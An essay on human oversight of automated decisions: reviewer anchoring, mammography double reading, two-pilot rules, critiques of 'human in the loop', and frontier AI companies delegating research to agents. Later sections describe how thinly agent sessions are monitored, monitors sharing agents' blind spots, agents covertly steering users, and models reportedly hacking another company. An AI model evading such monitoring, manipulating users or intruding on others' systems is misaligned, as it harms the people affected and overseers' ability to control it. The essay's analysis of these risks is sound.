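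*w*(1 − *k*)*p* + [1 − *w*(1 − *k*)]*m*.

Her own judgement therefore has an effective weight of *w*(1 − *k*). If her formal weight is 70% and *k* = 0.8, her effective weight is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%.

For example, suppose a reviewer would have valued a kitchen fire at €10,000, but she first sees the software's estimate of €6,000 and writes down €6,800. The office then pays 70% of €6,800 plus 30% of €6,000, which is €6,560. Her independent estimate would have been €4,000 higher than the software's, but her review raises the payment by only €560, so her effective weight is 14%. Raising her formal weight to 100% would not help much, because the office would then pay €6,800 and her effective weight would be only 20%.

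The value of 0.8 is an assumption, and *k* surely varies with the reviewer and the claim. A high *k* can also be appropriate. If the software has detected that half the kitchen was already due for replacement, the reviewer should move towards its figure. The problem with a fixed ratio is that the office's records contain *w* but not *k*, unless reviewers record a figure before they see the software's. An auditor could therefore confirm the 70% every year while the real human influence fell to almost nothing.

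### Two readers for a mammogram

Headcount rules are older than AI, so there is some evidence of what happens to them when machines improve. They rest on the idea that one person will notice what another misses. If each of two readers misses 20% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4%. But the second reader may add almost nothing if the same cancers are hard for both to detect.

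According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend that two readers examine each screening mammogram to find as many cancers as possible, but several countries struggle to do this because they lack experienced breast radiologists. Even with double reading, Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers in 2011–2016, according to figures cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

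The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over much of the second reader's work in breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI, in which software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each scan at low or intermediate risk, and two read each scan at high risk. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. If the other 10% had two, scans averaged 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% fewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a similar figure for the trial, a 44.2% reduction in reading workload. The AI group also had more cancers detected, at 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, with no significant increase in false positives.

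*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, the trial's final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, counted interval cancers because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer dangerous ones are missed. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that goal, but it did not establish that AI lowered the rate, because the interval includes 1. It did establish that screening with AI had higher sensitivity, catching 80.5% of the cancers present against 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both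 groups, so AI did not send more healthy women for further tests.

A radiologist still read every scan in this trial, so the human share of cases stayed at 100%, but the number of radiologists reading each scan fell from two to one for most women. The trial provides little evidence about human control, because radiologists saw the software's marks and the published results compare cancers found and missed, not how often a radiologist would have reached a different conclusion alone. The number of missed cancers probably matters more to a woman being screened than human control does.

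*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. Within the trial's margin of error, one radiologist with AI detected at least as many cancers as two radiologists. AI alone also met that standard, with a detection rate 0.98 times that of two radiologists. But scans the AI flagged went to a consensus conference, so people still took part in deciding which women to recall.

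The two-reader rule is open to change mainly because its purpose, finding cancers, is measurable. Missed cancers are usually discovered later, so researchers could test an alternative directly against the rule. The shortage of radiologists gave health services a reason to want the test. Health services also moved in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women in MASAI, done before the full results came in to check that detection had not declined. Even so, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes many programmes, including Germany's, as still requiring two independent radiologists.

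Such a trial would be harder for an insurer to run, because a wrongly refused claimant may never complain and no later diagnosis reveals the mistake. Without a good way to count errors, the insurer could not show that one reviewer with software does as well as two.

### Two pilots in a cockpit

Airlines have not been able to make the same change. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, explain that EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone, and argued that cockpits were already automated enough for this. The proposal could reduce the number of pilots on long flights.

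EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, commissioned research on whether flights with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as those with two. It concluded in 2025 that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It listed five concerns: detecting that a pilot is incapacitated, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physiological needs such as going to the toilet.

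Some reasons for having a second pilot don't apply to a second radiologist. A scan can wait if a radiologist falls ill, but if the only waking pilot falls ill, the aircraft needs another pilot who is ready to fly. Existing guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking control. Under the proposal, one pilot would be alone at the controls for periods of 120 to 150 minutes. In a simulator experiment, crews found it hard to work as a team again after an emergency ended the rest period early, partly because one pilot had just woken up.

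The evidence against the proposal is weaker than the conclusion might suggest. The same experiment did not find that grogginess harmed performance, though Rutten and colleagues cite earlier work in which grogginess lasted up to 35 minutes. They warn that one of the simulator studies had few participants, and say they could not judge how well some systems meant to support a lone pilot would work because manufacturers had not given them details. The research established neither that flying with one waking pilot is as safe as flying with two nor that it is more dangerous. EASA kept the two-pilot rule because it put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove it.

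IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further and argues that automation can add safety for two pilots but cannot make up for a missing one. Pilots have jobs at stake, while manufacturers and airlines have a financial interest in smaller crews. EASA has left the question open. It wants new cockpit technology proven on flights with two pilots first, and may then consider smaller crews. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) notes that the result was expected, since EASA had already said in January that cockpits would need to change.

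In the United States, exemptions weakened a rule requiring two pilots on some Cessna Citation business jets. Aerokurier's *Single Pilot-Verbot für Cessna Citation-Modelle* (2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had allowed exemptions since 1984. A pilot could fly alone if he met conditions in areas such as training and checks. In September 2026 the FAA announced that it would end the exemptions. According to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), a review had found incomplete records, improper training and falsified checks, and 13 of 14 holders of one type of exemption had lost it or failed to get it extended.

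The FAA also found that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations certified for one pilot. This doesn't isolate the value of a second pilot, because it compares them with different aircraft rather than the same jets flown by two pilots. The compliance problems seem more useful as evidence for fixed numbers. The FAA had replaced a condition that anyone can check by looking into the cockpit with several that it could check only through paperwork, some of which was false.

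### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 of the AI Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera with a watchlist. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, which are some of the conditions for real control. The duty does not apply yet, so there is no record of how well it works.

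The article already makes a large exception to its two-person requirement, which does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a person can lose their liberty or the right to stay in a country because of a false match. Lawmakers can therefore keep the two-person requirement in the statute and still require fewer people where it matters most, much as the FAA did with its exemptions.

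Where the rule does apply, its value depends on the two officers judging the match "separately". If both see the software's confidence score before they look at the faces, they may both anchor on it. Suppose each officer gives a match a score from 0 to 100 and moves 80% of the way from their own view towards the software's. The average of their two scores is then only 20% independent human judgement, the same as one officer's score. The second officer helps if she has not seen the first one's answer and if she notices different things. An inspector can't observe either condition directly, but the office can log the time of each confirmation, and two confirmations four seconds apart would at least be a reason to ask questions.

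## The case that the rule gives false assurance

Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. Officers could have rejected the match, and the police chief and all three companies behind the system blamed them for not investigating properly. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that human oversight rules encourage such blame by letting an organisation adopt a poor system because a person will check it, and then fault that person when the system fails.

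### Green's argument

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern risk-scoring tools that American courts and child welfare workers use. He grouped the documents by the role they give the person. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require that a person keep discretion over the decision, and the other seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

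He then argues that people cannot do what any of these policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions changes little, because a person already makes the final decision in most of the disputed cases, and an agency without such a person can comply by adding one who does nothing. People do exercise discretion, but often badly. London police believed far more face-recognition matches than they should have. When American judges overruled their software, they often did so to detain defendants it had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

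Green also doubts that the usual conditions for meaningful oversight help. Most reviewers in high-stakes settings already have the authority to override the system. Policymakers propose explanations to help reviewers understand the system, but explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Automation bias also persists after people are trained.

The more general argument behind these findings is that agencies usually buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This is a difficulty, but it proves less than Green suggests, because a reviewer who predicts worse than the software may still have information that the software lacks. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can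 have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion can correct the estimate, even if the software is generally better at estimating risk.

Crootof and colleagues also describe a case that both sides could use. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud. It sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes they did not check, and if they didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so review might not explain the whole gap. Still, a defender of final-decision rules can say that even poor review seems to have prevented many false accusations. Green could reply that an agency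 that is wrong in 44% of its reviewed accusations should stop using the system. Michigan later reversed 44,000 fraud cases and, after a class-action lawsuit, promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

Green's other main claim is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. His best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consider its scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning undermines the case for showing judges the scores at all, since they can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Requiring discretion reassured the court without making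 COMPAS any more accurate.

Officials clearly cite human oversight when they defend these systems. It is harder to show that agencies would use fewer bad systems without the rules, since some would buy the software anyway and run it with nobody checking, as Michigan did. *Loomis* is stronger evidence than most because the court made human discretion a condition of using the tool.

### Who takes the blame

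What happened in Detroit fits a pattern that Elish (2019) named in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to the machine absorbs the blame, although she had little control over what the machine did, and this protects the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. In a headline, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error". The operators had made a serious mistake, but they were relying on the information the designers had given them. Managers had also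 known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging, and chose not to shut the reactor down to fix it.

Aviation has something close to a final-decision rule. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation, even though software now does most of the flying. Elish argues that pilots have kept the responsibility even as control has moved away from them. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot handed control to pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They misread the situation, and the aircraft crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this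 aircraft.

Formal punishment can fall on the person in charge even when the system's design contributed to the failure. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the American destroyer *USS John McCain*, in which ten sailors died. The text on the ship's touchscreen was so small that neither helmsman noticed which station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

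The nearest person does not always take the blame, though. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and investigators blamed its software instead of the technicians. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and the investigation had gone on for months before the press reported it. Elish concludes that a moral crumple zone is most likely after a sudden, public accident. A wrongly refused insurance claim is usually neither sudden nor public, so our reviewer is less likely to be blamed by the press than by a manager who finds her signature in the file.

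The law can also place responsibility on someone other than the person making the final decision. In the Dutch cases on blocked drivers, the court and the regulator penalised Uber, not the employees on its risk team. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) recommends that lawmakers consider what each arrangement lets the person do, because failures are often outside that person's control. If they did, a final-decision rule need not make that person a scapegoat, but it could still lead to bad decisions.

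### What the person is for

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers often make a mistake before anyone reviews a case, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap" after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Software is consistent but inflexible, so lawmakers add a flexible person and expect to get the strengths of both. They may instead get a slow process in which the person adds her own biases and has no time to consider the circumstances of each case.

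The solution is to decide what the person is supposed to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, and the table shows how they apply to our insurance office.

| Role | What the reviewer would do | Could she do it by signing without reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and cases the software doesn't fit | No |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | No |
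| Justificatory | Give the claimant reasons | No |
| Dignitary | Make sure a person has considered the claimant as an individual | No |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Only by taking the blame |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the office has done something | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the decisions down | A little |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software would otherwise take | Yes |
| Interface | Connect the claimant with the system | Yes, if the claimant can reach her |

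Green's evidence that people cannot do the job is mostly about the corrective role, catching errors, so it says less about whether they can fill the other roles. A rule meant to stop an insurer from refusing 10,000 claims overnight might work even if reviewers caught few errors. But if the law doesn't say what the reviewer is for, nobody can tell whether the rule has worked, and the insurer can always point to some role that she fills. The roles also compete for her time, since she can't check files while she is on the phone with claimants.

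Crootof and colleagues disagree with one another about whether people or algorithms generally make better decisions, but they agree that lawmakers should regulate the whole system of person, software and organisation instead of simply adding a person.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) warns American policymakers against confusing "human presence" with "human judgment". He adds to Green's criticism mainly by looking at what happens over time. In his experiments, people relied more and more on AI that gave them direct answers, and they were worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later went wrong. A reviewer who is careful in her first week may therefore be careless by the end of the year. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

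In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental benefits. In engineering, a control loop sends information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine, and a person can supervise that exchange. A decision about a loan or a claim has no such loop, so the phrase suggests control that doesn't exist. Companies can also have a legal reason to use the label. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role.

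Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person is supposed to have on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. This is a good test, and our insurance office would fail it if its only evidence were signatures. But their case against oversight rules draws heavily on Green's, so it should not count as independent confirmation of his.

### Making the institution justify the system

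Green would replace the general requirement for human oversight with institutional oversight, which is control over whether and how an organisation uses a system. Before an agency could use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the plan in writing and get public approval. Green doesn't want to remove people and let the software run alone.

The agency would first consider whether the use should be banned outright, as Green thinks police face recognition should be. More accurate review would not answer his objection to face recognition, because it would only make the surveillance work better. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, software could make most or all of the decisions. If the decision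 needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. For uses between these extremes, people would decide by default, and the agency could use the algorithm only as far as good research showed it helped.

If the plan included a human reviewer, the agency would also have to show that she could do what it expected of her. Green suggests running experiments with ordinary people to find the obvious problems, then with the staff who would use the system, and monitoring the system once it is running. Our insurer would have to show by testing that reviewers with 7.2 minutes per file catch wrong recommendations before it could present them as a safeguard. EASA put a similar burden of proof on the manufacturers who wanted only one pilot at the controls.

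The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the council's permission before using it. He designed the scheme for governments. An insurer has no elected body to review its plan, so a regulator would probably have to do it.

One reply is that institutions face the same pressure as reviewers. At Three Mile Island, managers had workers cut corners when testing valves and recording the tests, to save time and money. Boeing misled the American aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 Max, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An agency that has already decided to buy a system has a strong incentive to design a study that the system will pass. Green himself notes that American campaigners won bans on face recognition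 only against strong resistance from agencies.

Even so, institutional oversight seems less vulnerable to this pressure, because an agency has to publish its reasons once and opponents have time to find the flaws, whereas a reviewer gives in alone, fifty times a day, and leaves no trace. The test of the reviewers is the weaker part of this oversight. If Spatola is right that vigilance declines with use, a result from before the launch will soon be out of date, and the agency itself controls the monitoring that should reveal this.

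### Letting the software decide and auditing the results

Others go further than Green and question whether people should check routine cases at all. This view goes back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Clinical prediction relies on an expert's judgement, and statistical prediction relies on a formula. According to Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026), a large body of research since then has shown that statistical prediction can outperform human judgement in some domains.

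When the software is usually right, a person with the final say can easily make things worse. Suppose the software makes recommendations on 1,000 claims, 30 of them wrong, and reviewers catch and correct 15 of the errors. If they also overturn more than 15 of the 970 correct recommendations, or about 1.5%, the office makes more mistakes than it would have without them. If the software improves until only ten recommendations are wrong and reviewers still catch half, they do more harm than good once they overturn more than five of the 990 correct ones, or about 0.5%.

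This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton imagines a dermatologist and a machine that each judge 90% of moles correctly but make different mistakes. If either flags a mole as possible cancer, the patient has a biopsy. This increases total errors but reduces missed cancers, which matter far more. A rule that only a person may refuse a claim works in the same way, since the office refuses a claim only if the software recommends refusal and the reviewer agrees. The firm argues more broadly that the human view should not always win. For example, a delivery truck should be able to pull over if its driver has fallen asleep.

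In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer (2026) makes the most direct case against routine human review. Palmer, who works in cyber security, compares such review to an 1865 British law that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. He accepts that AI can repeat the same error on a huge scale, but thinks testing before launch, live monitoring and automatic shutdowns control that risk better than a person checking every decision. He would also have a different AI model review some of the output, which would help only if the two models tended to make different mistakes.

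Suppose people at our office set the rules for paying claims, let the software settle all 1,000 a day, and audit a random 50. At 36 minutes per audited claim, this needs five reviewers instead of 20. Then an update makes the software wrongly refuse one claim in 100. If auditors recognise the error whenever they see it, they have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of finding at least one case within five days. They can then search the records for everyone else the error affected. If 20 reviewers signed every claim instead, each would see one of these refusals about every two days, and might correct it without noticing a pattern.

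Audits are much worse at finding isolated mistakes. If the software misreads one plumber's report, a 5% sample has a 5% chance of including that claim. Even an audit that works well finds mistakes only after they have affected people. In the example, the software has wrongly refused about 50 people by the end of the fifth day, and some of them may be living under a leaking roof. Palmer quotes the opposing view of the Global Privacy Assembly, an international group of data protection authorities, that oversight is "unlikely to be meaningful or effective if recourse is only available after" a decision has affected someone. He partly agrees. For a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, he would keep a person who can hear that individual and change the outcome. But many refused insurance claims seem to belong in that class, so for our office the exception might cover most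 of the cases people worry about.

A reviewer who catches few errors may also be the only person a claimant can reach. MIDAS charged people with fraud for not answering a questionnaire that many of them had not seen. An official whom claimants could phone could have learned this from a single call, even if she was bad at reviewing files. This is a good argument for having someone who answers the phone and can reverse a decision, but she doesn't need to sign every claim to do that. The office could have the 15 reviewers it no longer needs for signing handle appeals instead, but the case for auditing doesn't rule out dismissing them.

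The audit itself would be easy to cut. An office that reduces its daily sample from 50 claims to 20 will find fewer errors, so the software may appear to have improved. Collins has long argued for giving more decisions to AI and still thinks we should take the benefits, but he fears that competition between companies and between states could eventually leave people with no part in the decisions.

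## The case that competition shrinks whatever is reserved for people

Suppose our insurance office competes with an insurer that lets software settle every claim by itself. The rival pays claims within minutes and pays no reviewers, so it can charge less. Our insurer then has to drop the signatures or keep losing customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of pressure could take most decisions away from people even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

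Proponents of this case expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about things such as investment and suppliers. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then fall behind those that hand control to AI, perhaps until they could no longer compete. States would face the same pressure, because a country that relies on people for its defence or economic planning could lose ground to one that relies on AI.

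People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or buying from someone else, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these institutions depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and all of them can refuse to cooperate. If AI does their work, the government has less reason to listen to them. The closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample. It has large oil revenues and a responsive government, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its people heavily.

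If this argument is right, a final-decision rule could stay in force while people lose the control it was meant to protect. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still pass laws but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these politicians keep formal authority but lose most of their real authority.

Companies also have little reason to train people for work they expect to automate, and people have little reason to learn it. Our insurer might stop training claims handlers several years before the software is good enough to replace them. The law could still require a person to decide each refusal, but few people would know how to do it.

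Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical comparisons, and they have no data on companies that lost business because people checked their decisions. The claim that competition removes human steps seems easier to accept than the claim that institutions will then neglect people, because it depends only on employers cutting costs. Employers in Banerjee and Singh's model do this by keeping no more human work than the law requires.

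### Why the same human step costs more each year

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps less and less, because the remaining parts come to take up most of the time. The same is true of a process with a human step.

Suppose a process has 90 hours of work that software can take over and 10 hours of human review. Before software takes over, dropping the review cuts the total from 100 hours to 90, which makes the process 1.11 times faster. If software then does the other work 30 times faster, that work takes 3 hours, while the review still takes 10. Dropping the review now cuts the total from 13 hours to 3, which makes the process 4.3 times faster.

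More generally, let *A* be the hours of automatable work, *R* the hours of review and *s* the factor by which software speeds up the automatable work. Dropping the review then makes the process faster by a factor of

(*A*/*s* + *R*) ÷ (*A*/*s*) = 1 + *sR*/*A*.

This keeps growing as *s* grows. A company that keeps the review can never run the process more than ten times faster than at the start, because ten of the original 100 hours always remain.

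| Speed of the other work | Hours with review | Hours without review | Speed-up from dropping review | Share of time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 100 | 90 | 1.11 | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 19 | 9 | 2.1 | 53% |
| 30 times faster | 13 | 3 | 4.3 | 77% |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 0.9 | 12.1 | 92% |

The AI company Anthropic has met this problem in its own work. According to *When AI builds itself*, its engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because its AI model, Claude, was writing it. The company warns that lines of code overstate the productivity gain. Human code review became a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now also reads each proposed change. Anthropic found in a retrospective test that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

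Some of the example's assumptions do not hold everywhere. Dropping the review saves ten hours in every row of the table, so only the relative speed advantage over a rival who keeps it grows. That advantage matters a great deal to a company that profits mainly by being first, but less to an insurer whose customers would be content to hear two days later.

The example also assumes that the review takes ten hours however many people do it. If ten reviewers could split it, they would finish in one hour, and dropping the review would cut the total only from four hours to three. The total wages would be the same, so the company would be short of money for reviewers rather than time. Splitting the review works for a stack of separate claims but works badly for a large computer program that one person has to understand as a whole.

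Faster software also gives a company less reason to pay for review when a mistake only wastes work, because it can redo the job in three hours instead of 90. But a mistake that leaves a claimant without money for her roof harms her as much as before.

### What AI companies have handed over

AI companies are a useful test of the argument because they compete on speed and can use their newest systems before anyone else. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how these companies are delegating AI research to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The report distinguishes between doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

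Companies have gone furthest in handing work over to AI. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August.

Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is AL4 on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the results. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

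A person who approves the result of an AL4 task still has the final decision on it, at least formally. The rise to 26% therefore doesn't establish the claim in Pistillo and colleagues' summary that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and decisions to release models. Elsewhere in the report, Pistillo and colleagues interpret the figure more cautiously, as a sign that people probably no longer make the small decisions along the way.

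Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' sessions went to a person for review. Anthropic doesn't publish its total, so they calculate it from the share its monitoring software flags. The software flags about 100,000 session records a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 session records a week, or between one in a million and one in two million.

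This estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and counts only dedicated safety review, in which staff look for dangerous behaviour by agents. It excludes engineers reading Claude's code before using it, so people may examine much more than 0.01% of the agents' work.

Reading only a tiny share of the records also doesn't prove that people have lost control, since the 50 they read may be the ones that matter. Whether they are depends on the monitoring software that chooses them. On Anthropic's platform, this software also screens every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such software may share blind spots with the agents it monitors, and they propose testing whether the human reviewers catch what it misses.

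Even when a person steps in, the agents act much faster. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

### The decisions people still make

Companies have handed over less of their decision-making to AI than other kinds of work. People still set the main research goals, and senior staff and safety committees make go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but it has not said which.

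AI is making more of the smaller choices. In one Anthropic project, agents investigated whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

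It is less clear that AI makes better research decisions in general. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had its models suggest the next step. By April 2026, its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A company that let AI make all of these choices would gain in some cases and lose in others, so doing this would not yet clearly help it compete.

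Companies have automated the large, slow parts of their work first, which fits Amdahl's law. It also fits a simpler explanation, that companies delegate what AI does well and what they can easily undo. They may go on making go/no-go decisions themselves if they do so because these are hard to reverse. But if it's only because the decisions take little time, that reason will weaken as everything else gets faster and the decisions take up a larger share of the total.

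Suppose a company spends 25 weeks developing a model and its safety committee then takes a week to decide whether to release it. Skipping the committee would make the process only 1.04 times faster. If agents cut development to two and a half weeks, skipping the committee would make the process 1.4 times faster. Reserved decisions therefore seem safest when they are rare, but companies face more pressure to remove even rare ones once the work between them takes days instead of months. Anthropic already reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing all that waiting could make a session up to five times faster, although some of it surely happens while people are asleep or in meetings.

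Pistillo and colleagues count the handover as complete only when companies have given AI both the ability and the authority to make every decision. They write that AI companies expect this to happen between 2027 and 2028. An AI system that can do research alone has only the ability, so even if we knew when such a system would arrive, we wouldn't know when people would stop authorising its work.

People can also keep that authority but seldom use it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants' AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. They don't report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the agents' influence is unclear.

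There is some evidence that competition doesn't determine every decision. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. People made that decision even though it put the company at a competitive disadvantage. However, they made it after a public failure, and a company that stops after an accident may still not keep people in place to prevent one.

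Nearly all of these figures come from the companies, which choose what to publish and how to measure it. Anthropic based its 26% on internal records such as Slack messages. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, so it had reasons to look advanced to investors and careful to regulators. Outsiders can check little of this. The published version of the most extensive independent assessment so far, which covered Anthropic, left out most of the decisive evidence. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

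### Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

Armed forces have at least as much reason as companies to act quickly, but the United States and China have said that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people should keep control of that decision.

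The human step is easier to keep in a nuclear launch than in an insurance claim. The launch decision almost never arises, so having a person make it doesn't slow anything else down. A mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it, whereas an insurer's mistakes mostly hurt claimants. Rivals can also keep a slow human decision more easily if acting second doesn't mean losing. For example, a state whose submarines could retaliate after an attack has less need to launch within minutes.

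These promises are weaker evidence that people keep real control. The 2024 statement did not set up inspections, so neither government can confirm that the other is keeping to it. A president with only minutes to respond to a warning would also depend on what sensors and software reported. The president would make the final decision but might not have time to find out whether the warning was false.

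American policy is less strict about other weapons. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against very fast or very large attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

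The exemption covers cases in which a person would often be too slow to approve each shot. A commander must instead decide beforehand whether to switch the system on and what it may fire at. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, this can count as meaningful human control, but it is a different kind of control because nobody considers the particular target before the weapon fires. If rivals keep building faster missiles, more weapons will fit the exemption without anyone changing the directive.

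### Rules that bind every competitor

If every insurer must have a person decide refusals, none loses customers by doing so. Similarly, under Europe's two-pilot rule, competing airlines all pay for a second pilot, so none can undercut the others by flying with one.

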